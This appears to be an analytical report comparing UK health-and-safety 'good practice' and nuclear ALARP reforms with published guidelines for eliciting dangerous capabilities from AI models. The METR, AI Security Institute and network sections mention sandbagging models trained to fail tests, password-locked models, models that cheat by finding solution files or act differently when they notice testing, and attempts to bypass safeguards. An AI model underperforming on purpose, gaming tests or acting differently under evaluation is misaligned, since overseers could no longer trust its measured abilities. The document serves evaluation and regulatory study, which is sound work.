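In its circular on major hazards, HSE accepted that a measure may not be reasonably practicable at an old plant even if it has become good practice for all new ones.

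Suppose a shut-off system prevents £10,000 of expected harm a year. Building it into a new plant costs £100,000 and prevents £400,000 of harm over a 40-year life, so the operator has to install it. Adding it to a plant with 10 years left costs £400,000, because the operator has to stop production and cut into the pipework, and prevents only £100,000 of harm. The cost is four times the benefit, which is above Locke's factor of 3 for risks to workers. The operator of the old plant may still have to take a simpler measure. An alarm that costs £60,000 and prevents half the harm costs only 1.2 times its £50,000 benefit, so the operator should fit it.

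Regulators expect operators to look for partial upgrades like this. ONR wants operators of older facilities to compare them with modern RGP, even if the standards did not exist when the facilities opened. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) applies the same reasoning to ageing control systems in other industries, for which modern standards are a better benchmark than the ones their designers had.

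ONR limits when an operator can argue that a plant is too near the end of its life to be worth improving. It may accept the argument if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than 10 years away, and the risk is not intolerable. Without a fixed date, an operator could use the same argument repeatedly. If the plant in the example ran for another 10 years after all, the shut-off system would have prevented £200,000 of harm. Its cost would have been only twice the benefit, so the operator should have installed it at the start.

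A new plant can also have an old design. When a company builds several reactors of the same type, ONR may let it use the previous one as a template for the next, generally without reopening the earlier ALARP arguments. The company must still show that the risks are ALARP, and lessons from building and running the previous reactor may require changes to the next.

### Does ALARP mean that standards must always rise?

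The first of several fallacies about ALARP listed in HSE's staff guide is that keeping risks ALARP means continually raising standards. HSE does seek continual improvement in health and safety, but treats it as separate from deciding whether a risk is already low enough. Duty-holders should review new controls from time to time, but need not adopt every one. HSE also allows standards to fall. If sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly less dangerous than people thought, inspectors should accept weaker controls, provided the risk is still ALARP.

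Standards will probably rise more often than they fall. Technology tends to make safety measures cheaper, so a measure that was once disproportionate can become compulsory without anyone misapplying the test. Relaxing a standard also requires someone willing to propose it, and an inspector who agrees may be blamed for a later accident. A rising benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is asking for too much, and one also has to know why it rose.

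### Codes that fall behind

In 2011 Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, reviewed health and safety law for the government in *Reclaiming health and safety for all*. He supported the principle of Approved Codes of Practice (ACOPs), but found that some were long, technical or out of date. He recommended that HSE review all of them and finish the first phase by June 2012, so that businesses would know what changes to expect.

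HSE consulted in 2012 on plans to revise, merge or withdraw many of its codes. In July 2013 it withdrew L21, the ACOP for the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, and referred employers to shorter and more specific guidance. The regulations stayed in force, including the general duty on almost every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of risks.

When HSE withdrew L21 in 2013, the code lost the special weight that section 17 of the 1974 Act had given it in criminal trials. HSE needs a minister's consent to revise or withdraw an ACOP, and this procedure makes an ACOP slow to change as well as giving it authority. HSE can rewrite guidance whenever it likes. The withdrawal matters for AI testing because a testing guideline would most naturally support the duty to assess risks, which no longer has a general ACOP.

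### The complaint that expectations ratchet upwards

The nuclear industry has the opposite complaint. In 2025 the Prime Minister asked a taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to review nuclear regulation. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), concluded that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever-lower risks even where the benefit is negligible or the cost disproportionate. The taskforce thought regulators and duty-holders had concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable".

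#### The dose targets

The taskforce's clearest evidence concerns radiation. ONR's numerical targets each have an upper level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. For people outside a nuclear site, the objective in normal operation is 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year. ONR derives this from HSE's threshold for a broadly acceptable risk, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that the chance of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert. Dividing HSE's threshold by this rate gives 0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv.

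| Dose | mSv |
|---|---|
| Average person in Cornwall, per year | 8.3 |
| Average person in the UK, per year | 2.7 |
| Legal limit for a member of the public, per year | 1 |
| Recommended maximum when planning a single source, per year | 0.3 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 |
| ONR's objective for people off site, per year | 0.02 |

The taskforce considers the objective far too cautious because it is less than a hundredth of the dose the average person receives anyway, but that comparison is not enough to justify changing it. ONR's figure is the risk HSE calls broadly acceptable in all industries, converted into a dose. An objective of 0.3 mSv would correspond to a risk of 15 in 1,000,000, which is 15 times that level. The two figures also have different purposes, since 0.3 mSv is a ceiling for planners and 0.02 mSv is the point at which inspectors normally stop asking for more. Doubt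 about the model is a better reason to change the objective. The model's supporters accept that it is uncertain at very low doses, and some critics think radiation does no harm below a threshold.

The history of the dose objectives is stronger evidence of a ratchet. ONR's principles lowered them in 2006 because average doses in the industry had been falling, and ONR acknowledges that the reductions "were not prompted by reviews of risk estimates". The falling average shows that lower doses are achievable, but not that the cost of achieving them is proportionate everywhere. If each improvement becomes the starting point for the next objective, firms that do more than the law requires raise the standard for everyone. Defenders reply that the objectives are only there so that inspectors know when to stop seeking further reductions, but the taskforce found that inspectors and firms both treat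 them as targets.

#### Good practice as a set of requirements

Fingleton found a similar pattern with RGP. ONR's guidance is for its inspectors, but designers often read it as a list of requirements, and some call RGP "regulatory good practice". Features of the latest plant then become the minimum for the next. The taskforce objects that demands rise with "no clear link to an increase in risk", though a cheaper control could also justify higher demands.

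Two of its examples come from ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE wanted to build in Britain. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B as RGP, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The taskforce says that the alternatives were grossly disproportionate and that some would have increased the risk. ONR accepted the original design after a dispute that took significant time and money. On this account, the benchmark had not risen, and the inspectors had applied a practice that was not relevant.

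In the other example, Hitachi-GE added expensive air filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit, the filters reduce a person's dose by 0.0001 mSv a year and their annual risk of death by 1 in 200 million. Even if 1,000 neighbours benefited for 60 years, the filters would avert only 0.0003 expected deaths, worth about £600 at £2 million per death. Radiation experts caution against adding up such tiny doses, but the benefit is so small that the filters would fail the Edwards test at almost any realistic price.

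Fingleton blames duty-holders as well as regulators. Firms often add a safeguard because they expect it to be less trouble than arguing with the regulator, and some newcomers worry that objecting will harm their reputation. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by persuading its regulators to accept more proportionate protection against earthquakes.

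The taskforce did not cite the evidence for its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Readers therefore cannot check whether the inspectors involved would describe the disputes the same way. The examples show that overcautious decisions happen, but not how often, or how much they add to the price of a power station.

### What the taskforce wanted to change

Three of the taskforce's 47 recommendations directly concern good practice. Government, not regulators, would define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, and would direct regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. Regulators would revise their numerical targets and leave duty-holders to identify the applicable RGP, including practice from other hazardous industries. The taskforce considered a safe harbour, a fixed level at which a risk would automatically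 count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that regulators could override.

The third recommendation goes further and would use regulations under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The decision-maker would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, any relevant policy guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Including policy guidance would give published good practice some basis in legislation, which ONR says it now lacks.

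The taskforce argued that the case law is inconsistent, citing Lord Mance's remark in Baker v Quantum Clothing that the words "substantial disproportion" were an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. But that remark does not bind later courts. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed the recommendation and said it had important consequences well beyond nuclear power. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed to the taskforce a test that was the same in substance.

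The change could greatly affect which safety measures the law requires. In the earlier example of a plant that might explode, the operator would have to install a measure costing three times its benefit if neighbours faced a high risk. Under a test of simple proportionality, the operator could probably refuse. Industry groups that wrote their codes with gross disproportion in mind might have to weigh costs against benefits again, and until they did, firms would not know which parts of the codes still reflected the law.

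### The joint principles

The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a milder set of joint principles for nuclear sites, came out two days after the taskforce reported and creates no new requirements. It says that where definitive good practice exists and others have accepted it elsewhere, regulators should consider whether it can demonstrate ALARP without new studies. A duty-holder can rely on a "stand-alone" argument from good practice or from replication of an earlier design, if it is "genuinely relevant".

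Under the principles, the two sides should also identify the likely RGP at the outset and keep to agreed positions unless circumstances change, for example through new technology or lessons from other countries. Organisations should also guard against "ratcheting up" requirements. Identifying RGP at the outset would have helped in the fuel pool dispute, because Hitachi-GE and ONR would have discussed early on whether the Sizewell B limit was relevant. But ONR says it had long followed the principles, so publishing them may not change much unless inspectors and firms had been ignoring them.

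### The government's response and what followed

In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government promised to carry out the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. It said an expert panel would report by June 2026 on how the nuclear sector should apply the tolerability framework. The panel would also consider whether ONR should presume that broadly acceptable risks are ALARP, but would not revise the radiation model, the legal dose limits or HSE's framework for other sectors.

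The government was less clear about gross disproportion. In the main text of its response, it promised to define the term in legislation for employers in the nuclear industry. In its implementation plan, it promised regulations to clarify "proportionality", taking account of the taskforce's proposal. Defining gross disproportion would keep the Edwards test, which the taskforce wanted to replace. The response also describes the existing test backwards, as asking whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost. Ministers planned to consult in summer 2026 and finalise any changes before the end of the year.

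Guidance has changed faster than law. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. On 30 September, ONR published a policy on how its inspectors use RGP. According to a summary published with Wangmo's article, the policy lets inspectors draw on practice from outside the nuclear sector. ONR's consultation on its safety assessment principles closed on 18 September (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, nuclear-news, 2026).

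World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes other changes, including revised guidance on safety cases and better coordination between regulators, but no change to the legal test. In November, industry leaders and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply calling for further reform of regulation and delivery, according to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026).

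These changes to guidance apply only to the nuclear sector, and the joint principles expressly warn against assuming that they suit other regulators. Regulations under the 1974 Act could apply more widely, since the Act covers employers of every kind, but the government's wording suggests that it wants to help nuclear employers in particular. If the government limits the change to nuclear employers, "reasonably practicable" could have different meanings at a nuclear power station and a neighbouring chemical plant.

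### Critics of the reforms

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study science policy at the University of Sussex, argue that the government's programme rests on assumption instead of evidence. In a brief in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they say the government never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, downplays safety risks and denies trade-offs. They suggest part of the motive is military, because sustaining Britain's ability to build nuclear submarines costs more than £5 billion a year.

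The missing comparison is a fair criticism of the policy but less so of the taskforce, which took the commitment to nuclear power as given. The point about trade-offs is harder to answer. The government says that changing the legal test will not reduce the protection of workers or the public. Some savings could come from cutting paperwork and dropping measures that the law never required, such as the filters. But a test weaker than gross disproportion would also no longer require some measures that reduce risk. The government could argue that the money would do more good elsewhere, but it would then have to admit that there is a trade-off.

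### How fast can a benchmark change?

A duty-holder can cope with a changing benchmark if it knows which version applies to its work and what could change that. Treating old plant separately and agreeing the relevant practice at the start of a project both help, and the regulator can still improve the standard for the next project. Changing the legal test is more disruptive because it casts doubt on many practices at once. A reform meant to provide clarity made the benchmark harder to predict for the time being, because a company designing a reactor in late 2026 had to allow for new safety principles, overdue definitions of risk and a possible new meaning of "reasonably practicable".

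AI testing would put more strain on these arrangements. The operator of an old chemical plant can avoid an expensive upgrade if it would mean rebuilding the plant, but a developer can run a new test on an old model without rebuilding anything. A better prompt or scaffold may also reveal an ability in a model already in use, which counts as new knowledge about the hazard. The fuel-storage industry took four years to finalise its guidance after Buncefield, and a testing guideline that took as long would describe techniques for models that few people still used.

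A regulator could put the lasting requirements, such as how thoroughly to search and what to record, in a document that changes slowly, and list current techniques in guidance that it can revise quickly. Each evaluation could follow the version in force when it began, unless someone discovered a serious gap. The drawback is that the techniques, which largely determine whether a test finds anything, would be in the document with less legal weight. HSE accepted the same drawback when it withdrew L21.

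## What do published guidelines for capability elicitation tell a tester to do?

Several organisations have published guidance on capability elicitation, which combines lasting rules with techniques that go out of date sooner. Most of the documents cover how to run a test, but one covers only what a developer should disclose about it afterwards.

### METR's guidelines

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early and detailed procedure in March 2024. METR wrote it with autonomous abilities in mind, such as completing long computer tasks without human help, but meant it to work for other abilities too. The tester tries to estimate both what the model can do today and what it could do after a moderate amount of further work.

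METR gives three reasons for looking ahead in this way. Someone might steal the model and retrain it. If many people use it, some may find better prompts and tools than the tester did. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability, which is harder to hide from a tester who is trying to improve the results.

#### Preparing the model

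The tester begins with basic elicitation, which includes at least some fine-tuning, or extra training, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and keeps working towards a goal. The model also needs a good scaffold, which must at least let it reason step by step, run commands on a computer and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit into the text it can consider at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the tester uses the best-performing one.

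The tester then works on a development set, a group of practice tasks that are not in the final test. After each round, the tester finds out why the model failed and sorts the failures into three kinds.

| | Spurious | Real | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Easy to fix, and the fix works for nearly all tasks | No obvious fix, and more work may not help | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may cause trouble on others |
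| Example | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget |
| In practice | Fix every one | Make a good-faith effort | Fix the most important, or decide to correct them in the final test |
| In the final test | Correct every one | Leave as failures | Correct them only if the tester decided to do so during practice |

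A refusal counts as a spurious failure because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it, so it offers little protection against someone who has stolen the model. The classification is less obvious when a model gives up early. Abandoning a task with most of its budget unused is a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on each approach is a trade-off, because training the model to persist might make it waste time on hopeless approaches.

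METR gives three signs that a model's bad habit is spurious: an attentive person with no specialist knowledge can spot and correct it, testers could train GPT-4 to recognise it accurately, and the errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, if a model always expects tasks to be easier than they are, training can correct that habit. But if its estimates of how much work an approach will take are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR treats that as a real limit.

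The tester can stop practising after fixing all the spurious failures and dealing with every other major type. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important causes of failure is enough.

#### Correcting the final test

The tester then runs the model on the test set and again reads the failures. The tester can correct a failure by fixing its cause and repeating the task, repairing the individual mistake and letting the model continue, or counting the run as a success. These corrections save the tester from having to find every flaw in advance.

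It also gives the tester a lot of influence over the score. METR therefore asks for a written explanation of every failed run, so that a third party can read the transcripts (the records of what the model did) and check how the tester classified each failure. If the score is significantly lower after the tester excluded or repeated some runs, METR considers that evidence of gaming.

Other red flags concern the quality of the test. A low success rate even on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final ones suggests that the tester has overfitted by making changes that help only with the practice tasks. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts at one task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the scaffold may sometimes crash.

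A test can also overstate what a model can do, for example if the model has memorised a solution or a bug makes the software accept a wrong answer. METR makes these errors harder to correct than errors that understate the model's ability. A tester who wants to exclude a high-scoring task needs specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution, and not just a surprisingly good score. This stricter rule makes sense if the tester works for the developer, which usually benefits when a model looks less dangerous.

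#### The reference model and the declaration

METR tells testers to check their elicitation procedure by applying it to a familiar model, such as GPT-4, and seeing whether the score is reasonable. It also suggests an optional check with a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to perform badly unless given a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the lock should not affect the final score.

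The testers finish by writing a report that describes the results, the reasons for failures and any red flags. In it, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the result. METR's companion protocol reduces the standard to whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. The testers don't have to rule out that someone trying a hundred strategies would find one that worked.

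METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the whole evaluation in its companion protocol in about a month for a few million dollars. Under the protocol, the model's computing budget for each task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. For example, if a task takes an engineer eight hours at $50 an hour, the model's budget should be at least $800.

METR called its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. METR's *Resources*, an overview of the guidelines and its other evaluation tools, described the collection as an early working draft and warned that correcting failures could take a lot of labour.

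### How the corrections change the score

Suppose a tester runs a model once on each of 100 tasks. Of these runs, 40 succeed, 25 fail spuriously, 10 fail through trade-offs and 25 are real failures. The table shows four ways of scoring this test.

| Treatment of failures | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 40 |
| Repeat the spurious failures after fixing their causes, and 15 of the 25 succeed | 55 |
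| Count all spurious failures as successes | 65 |
| Count spurious failures and trade-offs as successes | 75 |

The uncorrected score does not follow METR's guidelines, but the other three scores can. Repeating a run gives a lower score than counting it as a success, because the model may still fail the task after receiving its full instructions. Counting all 25 runs as successes is quicker and more cautious. The difference between 65 and 75 depends on how the tester chose to handle trade-offs during practice.

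If a developer has promised to add safeguards when a model scores 60, whether the tester counts spurious failures as successes can decide whether the safeguards are added. An honest tester who counts them might report 65, which would trigger the safeguards, while an equally honest tester who doesn't might report 55. The first tester's score would also drop to 55 if they mistook ten spurious failures for real ones.

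METR's companion protocol partly deals with this by adjusting the measured score for improvements that further elicitation might bring. With a 10-point margin, the tester who measured 55 would also report a result above the threshold. The protocol's scoring is more complex than a simple percentage because it groups tasks by how long they take a person, but testers still face the same choices about which runs to count as successes.

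### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, treats elicitation as a series of experiments. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that its researchers developed for their own work on risks such as cyberattacks and criminal misuse. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

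#### Designing the experiment

Under the checklist, researchers should establish a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and carry out a pilot study. Suppose a researcher thinks a new search tool will help a model find software flaws. If the model solves 30 of 100 tasks without the tool (the baseline) and 42 with it, the researcher can estimate how much the tool helped. Choosing the analysis in advance prevents the researcher from looking through many comparisons for a flattering one. Before the institute pays for hundreds of runs, a pilot on a few tasks might reveal that the tool keeps crashing.

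Researchers must also avoid data leakage, in which information from the final test influences the work that comes before it. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whatever the prompt. The best prompt will typically score about 63% by luck alone. If the tester reports that figure, the prompt will appear to have improved the model's score by 13 percentage points, even though the model would score about 50% on new questions.

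Even without leakage, a technique may work on the practice tasks but fail in the final test because the two sets of tasks differ. The institute therefore asks researchers to deal properly with such differences, known as distribution shift.

Researchers report both failed and successful techniques in consistent formats. This saves colleagues from repeating the failures. It also makes a success easier to interpret, because one success in two attempts is more convincing than one in fifty.

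#### Prompts, scaffolds and evolving norms

The rest of the checklist concerns what the institute calls craftsmanship. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that could improve its performance. One such technique is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to reason in steps. The institute also describes more elaborate methods, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, or having copies of the model criticise each other's work.

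The institute treats some of this advice as "evolving norms", especially advice on the more intuitive or creative parts of the work, and a working group coordinates the effort to develop them. The institute can therefore revise its advice on scaffolds as models change without reconsidering the rule against data leakage.

It also uses elicitation to compare different kinds of attacker. A lone amateur might know only a few prompting tricks, while a well-funded group could build a system in which many copies of a model work together. Researchers can use this comparison to decide how much elicitation effort is relevant. Testing only simple prompts would be seriously inadequate for assessing the well-funded group, but a result that depends on months of specialist engineering is little evidence of the present danger from an amateur.

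Like METR, the institute reads transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* says the institute increasingly uses transcript analysis to supplement success rates. A success rate alone can't show whether a software bug made a task impossible, or whether more engineering would help the model solve it.

### The American draft

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026 that CAISI was seeking comments on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, until the end of March. The voluntary guide covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software runs and scores. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI systems.

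CAISI calls elicitation "performance optimization" and makes it one of four principles for designing a test. The others are that results should be comparable between models and reflect real use, and that the tester should control costs. These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt makes the test look fair, but the prompt may suit one model much better than another.

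Another difficult choice is whether to give the model internet access. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reported that CAISI considers internet access particularly consequential because a model may find the answers online. Blocking access prevents this cheating but may also hide what the model could do with a search engine, which most attackers have.

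Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that CAISI add reliability as a fifth principle and make repeated runs a basic requirement. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same system often produced different results when it repeated a task under identical conditions.

They were mainly concerned with systems that people depend on, where a 70% success rate may not be good enough. But when a tester is looking for dangerous abilities, an unreliable model can still be a serious threat, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Which of the two figures to report depends on whether the attacker could recognise a successful attempt and tolerate the failed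 ones.

NIST has other drafts in progress. Its *Guidelines* (2024) lists a second draft on managing the misuse of AI models, which was open for comment until March 2025. In August 2026, NIST (2026) invited comments on NIST AI 200-2, which also covers evaluation.

### The international network's guidance

A network of government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States, has built on CAISI's draft. Members met industry representatives and other specialists in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions the following February. The network continued the work at a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI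 measurement*. Its full guidance appears in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), dated 24 July.

That is less than eight months after the San Diego meeting, whereas the fuel-storage guidance took four years to finalise after Buncefield. The network moved quickly partly because it kept the scope narrow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers existing automated tests and is mainly for independent evaluators. It leaves out tests of AI agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, and refers readers to METR's 2024 protocol and other sources instead.

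#### Three separate sets of questions

The network considers tuning a model on the questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To prevent it, evaluators should divide the test questions into three sets where possible:

1. An exploratory set of about two to five questions, for trying things out by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving prompts and settings.
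3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator does not look at until tuning is complete.

With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final result. If the model answers 60% of those 50 correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to tell many models apart. With 1,000 questions and a final set of 250, the interval narrows to about 54% to 66%. The network accepts that its percentages are rules of thumb and that the number of questions in a set usually matters more.

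#### Settings and records

Evaluators should record each change they try, why they tried it and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they discarded, because even a reasonable final prompt doesn't show how many alternatives they tried.

Several settings need particular attention. Raising the "reasoning effort", which makes the model do more work before answering, generally improves performance but costs more. The company hosting the model also matters, because it may limit how much text the model can consider or run a compressed version. Evaluators can check for such problems by comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores. They should also state whether the model's safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and describe any attempts to bypass them.

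After running the test, evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures and unusual results. They may find that the model misunderstood the instructions, subtly refused or cheated by finding a file that contained the solution. Some models also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and the network warns that a model may have noticed even if its output doesn't mention it.

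The network tells evaluators to balance thoroughness against cost, but does not say what balance is acceptable. It also does not say whether a version of a test that needs less computing would count as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with a small budget should do first. Evaluators who cannot afford every step therefore have no agreed minimum to meet.

### A standard for reporting

Developers often describe their tests in a model report, also called a system card, which they publish with a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for what these reports should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum.

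Three of the criteria concern elicitation.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether its safeguards were in place | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differed from the released model's |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to bypass them | How rigorous those attempts were, or why there were none |
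| Methods | How the testers prompted the model and generated answers, and whether they used tools, a scaffold or fine-tuning | Much more detail, including how they designed the prompts and what limits they set on time or computing |

A developer probably earns half a point for methods if it writes that it used step-by-step prompting, a web search tool and a standard scaffold, with one answer per question and no fine-tuning. To earn the other half, it would also have to explain how it developed the prompts and how long the model could work on each question. With these details, an outside expert could judge whether the developer had stopped too early.

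The criterion on model versions also guards against assuming that a model always does better on dangerous questions without its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards, perhaps because the training that made the version without them more compliant also damaged its abilities. This complicates METR's advice to remove refusals by fine-tuning, and is a good reason to test both versions.

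Testers should also report whether they tried other conditions and, if so, the results. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation and 52.6% with a better scaffold. Adding more compute and taking the best of five answers raises the score to 63.7%. A reader who saw only the first figure would not know that further elicitation was still producing large gains.

McCaslin and colleagues generally recommend reporting the highest score as well as the average, since a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. They cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers that has also published a classification of methods for testing biological risks.

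Some details could help an attacker. A developer can leave these out of the public report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test, or score badly after eliciting a model's abilities thoroughly because it published few details. STREAM would make it harder to conceal an unfavourable test condition, as Arconic did with its cassette tests before the Grenfell fire, but only if the developer answers the questions honestly.

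Canada's contribution to a series of posts by members of the international network is also about reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to give readers enough information to understand and trust the results and use them responsibly.

### Where the documents agree and differ

The table compares the main documents. None is a complete manual for every kind of test.

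| Document | Main users | What it governs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guidelines | Developers and evaluators testing for autonomous abilities | Testing and a final report | Early working draft from 2024 |
| AI Security Institute's protocol | The institute's own researchers | Testing and internal reporting | In use at the institute, with some parts still evolving |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Testing and reporting | Voluntary guide, issued as a draft in January 2026 |
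| International network's guidance | Independent evaluators | Testing and record-keeping | Published in July 2026 |
| STREAM | Developers and readers of their reports | Reporting only | Version 1, for chemical and biological benchmarks |

METR, the AI Security Institute and the international network agree on much of the basic method. All three want testers to improve the model's performance before they measure it, keep practice material separate from the final test, and investigate failures instead of just counting them. This agreement is not entirely independent, because the network drew on the institute's protocol and CAISI's draft. STREAM has two authors who worked at METR, and one of its examples of good reporting describes checking transcripts for "spurious failures", which is METR's term.

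The documents differ on what the score should represent. METR wants to know what the model could do with plausible improvements. The network allows for that aim but says elicitation need not seek the upper limit of a model's abilities. A company choosing a customer-service model, for example, needs to know how it will perform in ordinary use, and a heavily engineered result could mislead the company. A guideline for testing dangerous abilities would have to state which of these testers should measure.

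METR also expects at least basic fine-tuning, while the network concentrates on prompts and settings. The difference probably reflects their intended users, since an independent evaluator often can't retrain a company's model. Two evaluators could therefore both follow published guidance but reach different results because only one had enough access to the model.

METR's guidelines and the network's advice also differ on how to treat failures in the final test. In the scoring example, suppose that 5 of the 25 spurious failures came from bugs in the test software and the other 20 from the model's habits, such as stopping too early. Under METR's guidelines, the tester corrects all 25, for a score of up to 65. An evaluator who applied the network's advice strictly would probably repeat the 5 runs with bugs but leave the other 20 as failures, because tuning had already ended, for a score of at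 most 45. The network's rule prevents testers from adapting their methods to the final questions, while METR's prevents them from missing an ability because of a bad habit that did not show up during tuning.

The documents differ on when a tester should stop. The AI Security Institute tells its researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that could help, which is demanding but hard to check. The network says the effort should depend on the purpose of the test and the available budget. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose what they did and leave readers to decide whether it was enough. METR's rule about the five most important causes of failure is the closest to a fixed minimum, but METR based it on experience, not on an experiment showing that five is enough.

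## Would the elicitation guidelines pass HSE's own tests for good practice?

HSE's definition of good practice covers standards for controlling risk, but METR's guidelines and the AI Security Institute's protocol describe how testers should measure it. If measuring a risk is not part of controlling it, neither document can become good practice in HSE's sense, however sound its advice.

### Does measuring a risk count as controlling it?

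On a narrow reading, METR's guidelines would not pass, because HSE asks what level of risk control a practice achieves, and testing a model achieves none on its own. A tester could follow every step of the guidelines, discover that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and leave the model as dangerous as before. Where an accident could have severe consequences, HSE also gives sound engineering and operation more weight than arguments about the probability of failure. A developer's claim that its model is too weak to do harm is closer to an argument about probability.

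The broad reading follows ONR's definition of a practice, which includes methods of risk analysis. Ordinary safety rules also support it. For example, someone tests the air in an empty fuel tank before a worker enters. The rule that nobody enters until the air is safe controls the risk, and it fails if the test is poor, even though the test itself removes no gas.

AI developers use capability tests in a similar way. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual sequence in *Declare and Justify*. The developer works out how a model could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, for example by not releasing the model.

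The comparison with the fuel tank holds only if someone has specified what decision follows from the result. METR's guidelines end with a report and a declaration, and the institute's protocol is about running good experiments. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover how to interpret results. A regulator that kept to HSE's wording could still recognise a larger standard that specified the tests, the result that requires a safeguard, and the safeguard itself. The elicitation guideline would then be one part of a standard for controlling risk, much as a method of risk assessment is one part of IEC 61511.

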